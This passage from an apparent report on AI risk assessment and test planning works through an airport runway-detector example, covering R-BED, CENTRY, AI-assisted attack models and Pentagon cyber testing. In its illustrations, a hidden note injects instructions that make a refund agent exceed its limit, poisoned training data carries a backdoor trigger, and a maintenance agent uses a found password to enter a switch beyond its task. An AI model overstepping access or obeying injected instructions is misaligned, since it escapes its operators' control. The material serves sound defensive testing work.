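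She would keep threat models but put them inside a wider safety assessment, an approach called security-informed safety. This makes her position a version of the joint framework in which safety takes precedence. She recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, the United States military's standard for system safety, and assessing each intended use of a model separately. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

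Her argument is strongest for components like the detector, which cause harm by being wrong, and weaker for agents. Most of the models she discusses, such as GPT-3, produce text or images, while the maintenance agent holds passwords and changes other machines. Security teams have long dealt with employees who exceed their authorized access, and the same methods limit an agent: few permissions, independent logs and a quick way to revoke access. Khlaaf's definitions make the rebooted switch a safety problem, because the system harmed its surroundings, but most of the useful controls come from security.

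The safety assessment she proposes also has a gap. It ranks hazards by combining severity with likelihood, but the paper doesn't cover how to estimate likelihood, which she calls an open problem for AI. Without those estimates, an airport might replace a subjective security score with an equally subjective safety score, although the safety assessment would at least list fog and the mowers as hazards.

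### What a wrong label costs

Sending every problem to one team is simple, but it either leaves tampering uninvestigated or wastes the security team's time. Suppose the airport has 100 unexplained missed vehicles a year, 96 caused by weather or dirt and four by tampering. If the maintenance team handles them all, it will clean the lens each time and never look for an intruder. If the security team handles them all and each investigation takes two days, it will spend 192 days a year looking for intruders in cases caused by weather or dirt.

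A shared first check would take much less time. Someone could spend an hour on each miss, checking file hashes, access logs and the weather. If they flag three of the four cases of tampering and wrongly flag five of the others, the security team has eight cases to investigate. The checks and investigations together take about 29 working days. The person doing the check would be most likely to overlook a painted truck, because painting a truck leaves nothing in the logs.

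A wrong label can also lead to the wrong test, and a pass then creates false confidence. If engineers blame fog for a failure caused by a backdoor, they may add foggy images, retrain the detector and stage 500 crossings with trucks that don't carry the trigger. The new detector passes, and the airport takes this as evidence that the problem is gone, even though the poisoned images are still in the archive. Engineers can just as easily make the reverse mistake and respond to a real fog failure with a penetration test, which may correctly show that the network is secure but doesn't address the detector's failure in fog.

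Sometimes neither team takes the case. After the maintenance agent reboots the switch, the security team sees a valid password and no outsider, so it finds no attack. The developer sees that the camera is working again and records a successful repair. Both are right about what they examined, but the agent still has the password. The article in Control Global quotes a warning about this kind of separation, which can prevent the people best placed to detect a problem from naming it.

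The airport could avoid this by opening two linked cases, one for the outage and one for the agent's behaviour, and requiring both teams to agree before closing either. The developer's contract would need to include this requirement and give the security team access to the agent's logs, because without them the team can't investigate why the agent entered the switch.

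## Putting numbers on AI and cyber risk together

Safety engineers and a security team who share one list of risks still have to decide which risk to address first. Four recent models quantify the risk from AI failures, attacks or both. All four define risk by likelihood and severity, but they divide up the harm differently, and each depends on some numbers that nobody has measured.

### R-BED: harm with and without a failure

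A detector can fail without harming anyone, and it can cause harm while working exactly as intended. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, therefore calculates harm from failure, harm from intended behaviour and harm from misuse separately. R-BED, short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, is a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. For failures, the expected loss is:

P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average severity of the harm

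The vertical bar means "given". The middle term is the chance that a failure gets past the controls around the model and harms someone. For one vehicle crossing the runway in fog, the numbers used earlier give 0.02 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $10,000. For 200 crossings a year, that comes to $2 million, the same total as before.

Harm from intended behaviour has no failure term:

P(behaviour) × average severity of the harm

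Suppose the detector correctly reports trucks that would have left the runway in time anyway, and controllers order 100 go-arounds a year because of these alerts. At $5,000 each, the go-arounds cost $500,000 a year, and a more accurate detector would not reduce that cost.

For misuse, where someone uses the system for a purpose it was not meant for, the expected loss is:

P(attempt) × P(success | attempt, controls) × average severity of the harm

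For example, a thief might watch the alert screen to see where the patrol vehicle is. This formula is the security product with its terms renamed, but some attacks may not belong here. An intruder who plays a recording of an empty runway is attacking the system more than using it, and Srivastava's worked example treats hidden instructions to an AI agent as a test for failures. An analyst could put the intruder under either heading, but putting the same collision under both would count it twice. When the overlap is unknown, R-BED gives a range for the total, from the largest single loss to the sum of all losses. If fog and attacks each cause $2 million in losses a year, the total is between $2 million and $4 million.

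R-BED adds up only harms measured in the same unit and does not convert deaths or lost privacy into dollars, so it does not produce an overall score. For severe harms, it also requires a stress scenario, which describes a bad but plausible event without giving it a probability. At the airport, this could be a power cut that disables the camera and the runway lights on a foggy night. The expected loss could be small even if the airport could not cope with such a night.

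### Inherent and residual risk

R-BED distinguishes a system's inherent risk, before any controls are credited, from its residual risk, after crediting the controls that testers have shown to work. A runway collision is severe and irreversible however good the backup sensor is, so the sensor does not lower its inherent rating. Lowering the rating because a sensor was installed would be circular, since the rating determines how much evidence the airport needs, and a lower rating would require less evidence that the sensor worked.

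Srivastava illustrates residual risk with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In three of 20 tests, an instruction hidden in a note makes the agent request a refund above its limit. Testers then force 25 such requests to see whether the payment system blocks them. It blocks all 25, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% limit set before the test. The developers add a check on the server, where the model can't change it, and an independent team forces 60 requests. None succeeds, and the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 6%.

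The recorded residual risk is therefore "up to 6% per forced attempt" rather than zero. The check has reduced the probability that a failure causes harm, but it has not reduced the probability of failure, because the hidden note can still make the agent request the refund. The agent gets a 30-day trial on 5% of support tickets because nobody has evidence yet of how it behaves in conditions close to real service.

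R-BED also estimates a control's benefit cautiously. In another invented example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the control and 1 of 80 does with it, so the harm rate appears to fall by a factor of 24. R-BED divides the upper end of the uncertainty range for the rate with the control by the lower end of the range for the rate without it. The result is 0.41, so testers could safely claim only that the control prevents about 59% of the harm.

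A monitor prevents harm only if it detects a failure, someone acts in time and the action contains the failure. If it detects 90% of failures, someone acts in time on 80% of those, and the action contains 90% of the failures acted on, the monitor stops about 65% of all failures from causing harm. This calculation assumes that the failures the monitor misses are no more dangerous than the ones it detects. That may not hold on a runway, where dense fog makes a truck harder for both the monitor to detect and a pilot to see.

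In R-BED, a major change to a model also invalidates test results that depend critically on it, while unrelated results remain valid. For example, retraining the runway detector for winter could invalidate the results of the fog crossings but not those of the network break-in tests.

R-BED is only a proposal so far. Srivastava states that nobody has tested whether it improves decisions and lists seven hypotheses for independent researchers to check.

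### CENTRY: a budget for each component

R-BED relies mostly on tests and periodic reviews, whereas Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continually while a system runs. They define risk as expected harm over a period:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the amount of harm it causes and p(ω) is its probability. CENTRY then divides the risk among three components and gives each a budget, the most risk it may contribute:

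R ≈ R<sub>data</sub> + R<sub>hardware</sub> + R<sub>model</sub>

Suppose the airport accepts a loss of $2 million a year and allows $1 million for data, $0.5 million for hardware and $0.5 million for the model. If the estimated losses are $1.4 million, $0.2 million and $0.2 million, the total of $1.8 million is within budget, but the data loss exceeds its $1 million limit. Under CENTRY, the airport would then have reason to act, for example by changing the data the system uses. The goal is to keep all three components within their budgets over a future period with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

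CENTRY observes only the AI system's inputs and outputs, so it must estimate these risks indirectly. It repeatedly predicts the next interaction and compares the prediction with what happens. It measures surprise as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the event, so an event assigned 50% scores 0.7 and one assigned 1% scores 4.6. It then infers which component's risk might explain the surprise, updates its estimates and, if necessary, intervenes.

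It can be hard to tell which component caused a failure. A missed truck in fog could result from too few foggy training images, an overloaded computer that drops frames, or a model that handles low contrast badly. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal the cause, and describe the split as a tool for diagnosis and budgeting rather than a claim about causes. They suggest training CENTRY on cases with evidence of the cause, such as controlled experiments and incident investigations. A tester at the airport could produce such cases by deliberately slowing the computer, or by removing the foggy images and retraining the model.

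The basic version also has no term for the controller, although the framework allows extra components. Surprise is an imperfect sign of danger. If the detector had always missed trucks in fog, CENTRY might learn to assign a high probability to no alert on foggy mornings, so a dangerous miss would not register as surprising. Banerjee and Raju prove that CENTRY can keep risk within budget under certain assumptions, including that its probabilities are well calibrated and that effective interventions are available. A tester would need to check those assumptions.

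### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers estimate the likelihood of rare disasters using probabilistic risk assessment, a method that long predates modern AI. They draw a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, or an event tree, which traces a first fault forward to its possible results. They then combine the known failure rates. For example, if cooling fails only when both pumps fail, and each pump independently fails once in 100 demands, cooling fails once in 10,000 demands.

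Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this doesn't transfer directly. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid. Its behaviour can change with each new release, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. General-purpose AI can also cause harm well beyond the system itself, through the people and institutions that use it.

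Their version therefore starts from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access. Assessors work forwards from each to possible harms, and backwards from harms to what would make them possible. For the airport's maintenance agent, they might work forwards from its ability to use passwords, or backwards from a failure of the runway lights. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

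In place of exact probabilities, assessors choose bands that span orders of magnitude. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the framework's ten-level risk matrix and its formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

Bands show how uncertain each estimate is, but the uncertainty grows as assessors multiply them. If each of the three terms is known only to within a factor of ten, the product is known only to within a factor of 1,000. That could be precise enough to separate a trivial risk from a catastrophic one, but not to choose between two ordinary controls.

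### Modelling AI-assisted attacks

The most detailed numerical work concerns criminals and governments that use AI to attack ordinary computers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, the yearly loss is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

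They break an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving between computers and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the step before. Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, an attack has five steps that each succeed half the time, and a successful attack costs $400,000. About 3% of attempts succeed, and the expected yearly loss is $2.5 million. If AI raises each step's success rate from 50% to 60%, almost 8% of attempts succeed and the expected loss rises to $6.2 million.

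The models begin with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. The researchers took the baseline numbers from crime statistics, threat reports and case studies, and one expert reviewed each model. They then used two sets of test tasks, or benchmarks, to estimate how the numbers would change with better AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts read a task and estimated, for example, how many groups would launch attacks if AI could solve it.

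The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value and a level of confidence, then discussed the results with the others and estimated again. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 estimates from each of them. To scale up, the researchers also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts and produce estimates across the scenarios. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

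The estimates are connected by a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity depends on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. Setting a benchmark result at the top therefore changes the probabilities below. A computer then runs the model many times, each time picking one expert and drawing all the values from that expert's ranges, so that a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. The result is a spread of yearly losses instead of a single figure.

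For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model uses a distribution with the mean (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the number of groups is most likely ten but could be anywhere from five to 45, the mean is 15. The mean can therefore be much higher than the experts' best guess.

With the best AI scores available in October 2025, the estimated loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI helping attackers make more attempts, and in others from AI making attempts more successful or more damaging.

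The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total loss, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Their average was above the middle half of the simulated results because a few very large losses pulled it up. For example, if nine runs give $1 million and a tenth gives $100 million, the average is $10.9 million.

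Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Even the "current" estimates describe AI that is now more than a year old.

### Measured and judged inputs

None of these models turns test results into risk without someone's judgement.

| Model | Inputs that can be measured | Inputs that people judge | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-BED | Failure rates, performance of controls | Attempt rates, tolerable limits, stress scenarios | Upper bounds and a deployment decision |
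| CENTRY | Inputs and outputs of the running system | Starting beliefs about components, budgets, amount of harm | Continually updated risk ratings and interventions |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Results of tests and red teaming | Likelihood and severity bands | Report card |
| Models of AI-assisted attack | Benchmark scores, some past attack data | The effect of AI on attackers, attempts, success and damage | Spread of yearly losses |

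The judged inputs matter most where attackers are involved, since tests can't show how often anyone will attack.

### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Like Cox, Srivastava warns that attackers respond to a system's controls, so an estimate holds only for the system version and amount of attacking effort tested. Murray and colleagues let the number of attempts rise with AI capability but assume a fixed type of target. In a real attack lasting weeks, defenders notice activity and respond, and the attacker changes approach.

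Jackson and colleagues discussed this and other problems at a workshop with 22 experts. They describe another Bayesian network that includes defences and estimates whether a threat has crossed a threshold for action, such as pausing deployment. But arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Modellers can add a copy of the network for each month, but they then need many more estimates.

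Many at the workshop preferred to keep the models simple and update them when something important changed, such as the release of a much more capable AI. This requires staff, which participants worried the field lacked. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation with a chapter on measuring risk and capability, opens by warning that AI is changing cybersecurity faster than the mechanisms society relies on to secure its systems. A baseline from before attackers used AI widely will also become harder to update, because investigators often can't tell how much AI contributed to an attack.

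### Failures with a common cause

Suppose the detector misses 2% of trucks in fog and the sensor buried in the runway misses 5%. If their failures are independent, both miss the same truck 0.1% of the time, and the expected loss from fog falls from $2 million to $100,000 a year. But a power fault or a layer of ice might affect both. If the sensor fails every time the detector does, both miss 2% of trucks and the sensor saves nothing. R-BED therefore uses the whole range of possible rates for both missing the same truck, from 0% to 2%, until a test shows that the failures are independent.

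Models of AI-assisted attack have a similar problem, because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A model with ten uncertain numbers has 45 pairs that might be related. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that none are.

Murray and colleagues do better than this, since each step depends on the one before and on the benchmark score. They argue that conditioning on only the previous step is enough, because a single failed step ends the attack. This is safe if reaching one step means all earlier steps succeeded, but their method doesn't require the steps to be in the order an attacker takes them. Including every possible connection would also be impractical, because a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 separate probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them.

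### Events with no record

Testing alone can't establish that a very rare event is rare enough. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, as with the injected instructions, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. American aviation rules limit some catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. By the same calculation, showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

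Modellers respond by dividing the rare event into more common ones. An airport can test how often the detector misses a truck and how controllers respond, even though it can't wait for enough runway collisions to measure a rate of one in 25 years. This works well when testers can observe each step and understand how the steps are related. It works less well for a catastrophic AI-assisted attack, where some steps have never happened.

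Nobody can check the final result against history either. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the worst AI disasters these models describe have not occurred, and waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could give novice hackers an AI assistant in a randomised trial and compare their success at one step of an attack with the experts' prediction. A good match would support the model's estimate for that step, but not its estimate of how many criminals would attempt the attack.

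### From benchmark scores to probabilities

A Cybench score measures what an AI system can do in a test, so solving 55% of the tasks does not mean succeeding in 55% of real attacks. Nor does the score show whether a criminal will use the system, against whom or with what result. Cybench rates a task's difficulty by how quickly the fastest human team solved it, so a tedious task can look harder than it is. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), although one of the nine scenarios is a phishing attack.

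The modellers accept that scores are not probabilities, so they ask experts to translate them. But the experts disagree and sometimes make mistakes. One estimated that a quantity would be three times lower with AI help than without it, and another gave the same estimate for every task regardless of difficulty. Using a language model as the expert is cheaper but circular, because the estimate then comes from the kind of system whose risk the modellers are trying to estimate.

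Jackson and colleagues' better reply is that decision-makers already make these judgements without writing them down. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't appear, reviewers can find out which number was wrong, which they couldn't do if the prediction were only that damage would rise "significantly". Jackson and colleagues also recommend using several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different figures for the yearly loss but both show that better access controls would reduce it more than staff training. Such agreement is useful for choosing controls, provided the models don't all rely on the same benchmark and the same nine experts. It's less useful for deciding whether an AI is safe enough to release, since that depends on the size of the loss, which a model that covers only some scenarios is likely to underestimate.

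### Finding the number that matters most

A tester can use these models without trusting their totals. In a sensitivity analysis, the tester changes one number at a time across its plausible range and sees how much the result changes. For the runway, suppose that simulator sessions have included 100 missed trucks, one of which led to a collision. The other ranges come from the earlier calculations.

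| Unknown number | Plausible range | Expected yearly loss from fog or attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fog misses that end in a collision | 0.18% to 5.4% | $0.4 million to $10.9 million |
| Attempted attacks a year | 0.005 to 0.3 | $0.1 million to $6 million |
| Share of trucks missed in fog | 1.1% to 3.6% | $1.1 million to $3.6 million |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 22% to 61% | $1.1 million to $3.1 million |

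The largest uncertainty is how often a missed truck leads to a collision. If the tester simulated 400 more misses and saw four more collisions, the range for fog losses would narrow to between $0.9 million and $4.6 million. Another 500 staged crossings with the same miss rate would narrow the detector's range only to between $1.3 million and $3.1 million. The attack rate is also very uncertain, but more testing can't measure it.

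As with the message authentication code, a number may be very uncertain without affecting the decision. Suppose the buried sensor costs $300,000 a year. If it detects 95% of the trucks that the detector misses, it is worth buying even at the lowest estimate of what fog costs the airport, because it would save about $335,000. But if it tends to fail in the same conditions as the detector, it might not be worth buying even if fog costs the airport $2 million a year. So the tester should first find out how often the sensor and the detector fail together.

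This requires little extra work. The airport can switch on the sensor during the 500 crossings it already plans to stage in fog and check whether it detects the ten or so trucks that the detector misses. If the sensor detects nearly all of them, it is probably worth buying. If it detects half, it pays for itself only if fog costs at least $600,000 a year, and the tester should run the extra simulator sessions next.

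## Turning a list of risks into a test plan

To turn the foggy crossings, the buried sensor and the extra simulator sessions into a test plan, the airport still has to decide how thick a fog to test in, which attacks to try, how often to repeat the tests after retraining, and what result would be good enough to switch the system on. Planners usually start by limiting the test conditions, because every later number depends on them.

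### Bounding the conditions

The airport might define the runway camera's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work) as visibility of at least 300 metres, any hour of the day or night, vehicles at least two metres long, and a lens cleaned within the past week. Testers then know which conditions to sample, and nobody can use results from a dry July afternoon as evidence that the camera works on a January night.

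The idea comes from automated driving. In her 2023 work for Trail of Bits, Khlaaf proposed using it for AI systems in general. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so an assessor cannot finish listing its hazards without first specifying the use. The domain for the airport's maintenance agent would state which machines the agent may contact, which commands it may run and which documents it may read. With those limits written down, a tester could have frozen the camera, left an old password where the agent could find it and checked whether the agent stayed within the limits.

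A narrow domain can also hide a risk. Suppose 50 of the 200 vehicles that cross in fog each year do so when visibility is below 300 metres. Excluding thick fog from the domain improves the detector's score, but those 50 vehicles still cross the runway. The plan therefore needs tests just outside the domain to check whether the alert screen shows that the system is unavailable and whether controllers go back to confirming by radio that the runway is clear.

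An intruder can also take the detector outside its domain by dimming the video, and may do so because the airport ruled out those conditions. The airport can therefore use the domain to limit its claims about accidents, but not to shorten its list of attacks.

### Six activities that set the scope

Within these limits, planners have to decide which failures deserve the most testing. For cyber risks, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has published a detailed procedure in *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that applies to all its systems. A cyber working group does the planning and should include AI specialists where appropriate. The group has six recurring activities.

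| Activity | What the group might do for the runway camera |
|---|---|
| Examine the cyber requirements | Replace "resists tampering" with "raises an alarm within ten seconds of any altered frame" |
| Examine current threat assessments | Find out whether anyone has attacked this model of camera |
| Characterise the attack surface | Draw every way in, including the supplier's training archive |
| Support the criticality analysis | Work out which parts a safe landing depends on |
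| Use prior test results | Check that earlier repairs still work |
| Conduct a mission-based cyber risk assessment | Rank the possible attacks by their effect on landings |

According to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, the Department of War's web page summarising the process, the risk assessment uses the results of the other five activities. The activities recur because any of those results can change. The manual's reasons for reassessing a system include new software releases, newly found vulnerabilities, new attack methods and changes to the mission.

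The manual also restricts how testers may use the risk assessment, which should inform future testing without limiting it. A plan may not leave out a component because it has unrepaired weaknesses, and testers may not change the plan because they know something will fail. Without this rule, an airport that knew about the camera's weak checksum could drop the video link from the test and report that the system had passed everything.

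### Mission-based cyber risk assessment

A mission-based cyber risk assessment ranks possible cyber effects by the damage they would do to the task the system serves. An outdated web server that holds only the canteen menu would rank near the bottom, even though an ordinary vulnerability scan might put it at the top because its flaw has a high severity score.

The Pentagon's manual sets minimum inputs for the assessment, including the system's design, current intelligence about attackers, known vulnerabilities, the incident response plan and at least one mission scenario. The group has to analyse possible attack paths and assess the risk each poses to the chosen mission. It also has to hold a wargame with people who attack systems, people who defend them, operators and design engineers.

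A cyber table top is one way to meet these requirements. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes it as lighter and cheaper than other methods. An operational team tries to carry out a realistic mission, an opposing team tries to stop it with cyberattacks, and a leadership team runs the exercise. Analysts then hold three working meetings to fill in the likelihood and mission impact of each attack, plot the attacks on a five-by-five risk matrix, and recommend repairs or tests.

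At the airport, the operational team might have to land 12 aircraft in an hour of fog while two vehicles cross the runway. The opposing team announces that it will replay a recording of an empty runway on the controller's screen. In clear weather, the controller would probably see the vehicles through the window and send the aircraft around, but in fog the controller has only the screen. The attack therefore ranks far higher in fog, and a group that wargamed only clear weather would test it too little.

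The final matrix has the problems Cox found in such grids, and someone still has to judge how likely each attack is, with no more evidence than before. But the exercise also produces detailed attack scenarios, and a tester can stage the replay attack in fog whether the group rated its likelihood at two or four.

The method covers only risks from cyber events, so it would leave out fog when no intruder is involved. The airport could hold a second round in which the leadership team introduces failures that don't involve an intruder, such as a dirty lens or a controller busy on the radio. The airport would then measure both kinds of scenario by the same outcome, whether aircraft land safely.

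### From a finding to a test

Sarah Standard's *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (2025) follows a fictional emergency-vehicle system from its first risk assessment to individual tests. Standard is a deputy director in the Pentagon's developmental testing office. In the example, a cloud service manages the fleet, a gateway in each vehicle handles its communications, and crews use a terminal connected to the gateway.

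The planners first rate each way into the system from one to five on two scales, the feasibility of an attack and the capability of the adversary. The network that links a vehicle's electronic parts gets four for feasibility, because it can't check who sent a message, and five for capability. The terminals' USB ports get one for feasibility, because the owner has disabled them and filled them with epoxy, and four for capability, because adversaries are skilled at using such ports. Suppliers of the gateway and terminal get five on both scales, because test agencies have already demonstrated successful attacks of this kind.

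Keeping the two ratings separate helps the tester. The low rating for the USB ports depends entirely on the epoxy, which someone can check for on a sample of terminals in an afternoon. A combined score would not show that such a quick inspection could overturn the low rating.

The risk assessment then finds that an attacker could cut off the navigation data that the gateway sends to the terminal. Crews would no longer know where vehicles are, which would harm fleet management, one of the system's three missions. The planners rate the impact as high and derive numerical requirements from it. After a compromise, the system must switch to a limited mode within 60 seconds, keep reporting each vehicle's position with a delay of at most ten seconds, and keep basic emergency communication working 90% of the time. The planners then divide these requirements between the gateway and the terminal. In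 the resulting test, the team simulates an attack through the vehicle's internal network and checks whether the gateway detects it, isolates the terminal and starts the limited mode.

Even this careful example shows how hard it is to write a testable requirement. In the test, the gateway must start the limited mode in less than five seconds, while the requirement allows 60. The two figures are compatible if one covers starting the switch and the other completing it, but a contractor and a test team could easily argue over what each figure covers. Another requirement is that the system must detect attempted compromises "with 95% accuracy". If attacks occupy 1% of the minutes in a test, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right in 99% of them. The planners would need separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms.

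Planners also need to settle access early. Standard advises them, "If it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". An airport that wants to test its detector properly would have to ask for the model file, the labels and a record of each retraining before it signs the contract, because the supplier has little reason to hand them over afterwards.

### The missing appendix on AI

Standard's example contains no learned components. Her slides list Appendix M, a separate online supplement to the Pentagon's cyber testing guidebook that would cover cyber developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. It was due in August 2025 and was presumably meant to address the AI-specific cyber risks that the February 2025 guidebook left out. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it publicly.

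The February 2026 manual fills little of the gap. Its table of attack surfaces has one row for AI, which lists poisoning of training data and parameters, model extraction, and "altered analytics and other attacks" for planners to consider. It doesn't name evasion or prompt injection, so they have to fall under "other attacks". None of the 26 types of test the manual describes is specific to AI.

One of the 26, concurrent cyber and non-cyber testing, would still help the airport a great deal. It combines attacks with ordinary performance tests. A team could dim the video slightly at dusk, drive the green truck onto the runway and have a controller work a normal shift. This would reproduce the conditions of the accident that separate safety, security and AI tests would all have missed.

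A Department of Defense guide to tailoring cyber risk management for AI provides some of what is missing. It advises owners to set security objectives as early as possible because AI systems' missions vary so much, and it maps security requirements to AI systems. The National Academies committee had recommended in 2023 that testers add attacks on the AI component's confidentiality, integrity and availability to conventional cyber tests. A planner can combine the guide and the recommendation with NIST's classification of attacks to write a substitute for the appendix, but two planners working separately would probably write different ones.

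### TRAITES: where, at what level and how often

In *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (September 2025), Lanus, Meno and Freeman of Virginia Tech propose a way to organise tests of learned components alongside all other tests. They argue that testers already know how to test complex systems and should concentrate on what AI changes. Domain experts, safety tests and security tests are as useful as before. But with AI, both the requirements and the functions come partly from data, the connections between AI and other parts give attackers new openings, and testers may be unable to study the system one piece at a time.

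TRAITES first assigns each risk to a stage of the AI's life cycle, from data collection through training and testing to use. That stage is the earliest at which a test could detect the problem. If labellers overlooked yellow mowers, checking a few hundred labels before training could reveal the mistake. After installation, finding the same fault might require closing a runway and borrowing a mower. Attacks can occur at several stages, so Lanus and colleagues list poisoned initial data separately from hostile updates to a model already in service.

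The framework then sorts tests into four levels, each of which depends on the ones below it:

1. **Existing system and its setting.** Testers check the camera, the network and the alert screen, and make sure they have a trustworthy record of where each vehicle really was.
2. **Learned component.** They measure the detector on images that its developers have not seen.
3. **Integration.** They test the detector with the alert rule, the buried sensor and the controllers.
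4. **Schedule.** They decide when to repeat the tests, given how often the model and its surroundings change.

The order matters because an error at one level distorts the results at the levels above it. If the clock on the vehicle record is ten seconds slow, testers will count correct detections as false alarms, and they won't be able to discover the mistake from the detector's score alone.

For the last level, Lanus and colleagues match the test schedule to how the system changes. Developers can test a system once, at the end of development, if they never update it; otherwise they need to test it after each update. If they retrain a model every week but test it every month, about three in four versions will enter and leave service untested. A system that learns continually needs near-continuous testing, but nobody can test every input, so each test needs a trigger, such as a drop in alerts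 below a baseline. Setting that baseline requires a history long enough to show what is normal.

The runway detector belongs on the periodic schedule because of its winter retraining. But a fixed model may need repeat tests too, because its surroundings change. If the airport resurfaces the runway with darker asphalt, last year's test no longer reflects the actual background. Lanus and colleagues include environmental change among the reasons for choosing a schedule, so their one-time test suits only a fixed system in unchanging surroundings.

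The slides recommend TRAITES but report no trial of it. A planner can use it to decide that a risk belongs to integration testing, but it has no formula for dividing a fixed budget between integration and data. The airport would still need the expected losses to do that.

### Between the test points

Once planners know what to test, they choose the exact conditions. Engineers often do this with designed experiments, which vary several factors together in a planned pattern and fit a curve to the results. This method provides a lot of information from a few tests, but it depends on the curve being smooth.

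Suppose testers stage 50 crossings at each of four distances, 300, 400, 500 and 600 metres, and the detector misses one truck at each distance. One miss in 50 is compatible with a miss rate of up to nearly 11%. If the analyst assumes that distance has little effect and pools all 200 crossings, the upper limit falls to 5%. The analyst would use the same limit for a truck at 450 metres, a distance that was not tested.

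The improvement came from counting crossings at one distance as evidence about another. A learned detector can behave differently at distances between those tested, so the 200 crossings may provide almost no evidence about 450 metres. In that case, the calculated range is too narrow, and collecting more data at the same four distances would narrow it further without correcting it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) raises the same problem for black-box components in untested scenarios.

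Random sampling avoids the assumption. If testers draw distances, vehicles and hours at random, in the proportions in which they occur on the real runway, the share of misses estimates the overall miss rate, even if the detector's performance changes sharply between similar conditions. But the estimate doesn't show which conditions the misses occur in. A fault that affects only the far corner at dusk might account for one crossing in a thousand and never appear in the tests.

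Combination tests spread the trials more deliberately, for example by covering every pair of values. The five factors counted earlier include 20 kinds of vehicle, 50 positions and 24 hours. Covering every pair takes at least 1,200 tests, since positions and hours alone form 1,200 pairs. These tests would catch a detector that always fails for one kind of vehicle in one kind of weather. To be sure of catching a fault that needs a particular vehicle, position and hour together, testers would have to cover every triple, which takes at least 24,000 tests. Few airports could stage that many, but a computer could run them on altered images.

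Testers have to search for the worst cases. They can start with a truck that the detector barely found, with a score of 0.55, change the light or the angle slightly, keep whichever change lowers the score most, and repeat. They can do most of this in simulation, then try the worst cases on the runway, because a simulated failure may be a fault in the simulator. An airport needs this search if one bad condition can persist, as when a truck breaks down and stays in the same spot, or if someone else can choose the conditions.

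Testers need to keep the results of a deliberate search for failures out of the average miss rate. Suppose 500 random crossings produce ten misses, and 200 crossings in deliberately difficult conditions produce 60. Combining the two sets gives a miss rate of 10%, which describes neither ordinary operation nor the worst case. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the result depends on where and how long the testers looked.

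### Civil testing standards

Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international series of software testing standards, planners identify and analyse risks, decide how to treat each one and base the test strategy on the results. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification, applies the series to AI systems.

The civil series is broader than the Pentagon's manual because it covers any software and any kind of failure. Under it, one plan could cover from the start both the risk that the detector misses trucks in fog and the risk that an intruder alters the video. The series also separates product risks, which concern the system, from project risks, which concern the work of building and testing it. For the runway detector, an important project risk is that winter ends before the testers have had enough foggy days.

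The Pentagon manual is stricter about method. It requires a wargame in which attackers, defenders and operators argue through a scenario together, whereas the civil series lets an organisation choose how to analyse its risks, so a manager could fill in a spreadsheet alone. An airport could reasonably use the civil process for its overall plan and the wargame for its cyber risks, but neither document specifies how many trucks the detector may miss.

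### How many crossings the runway needs

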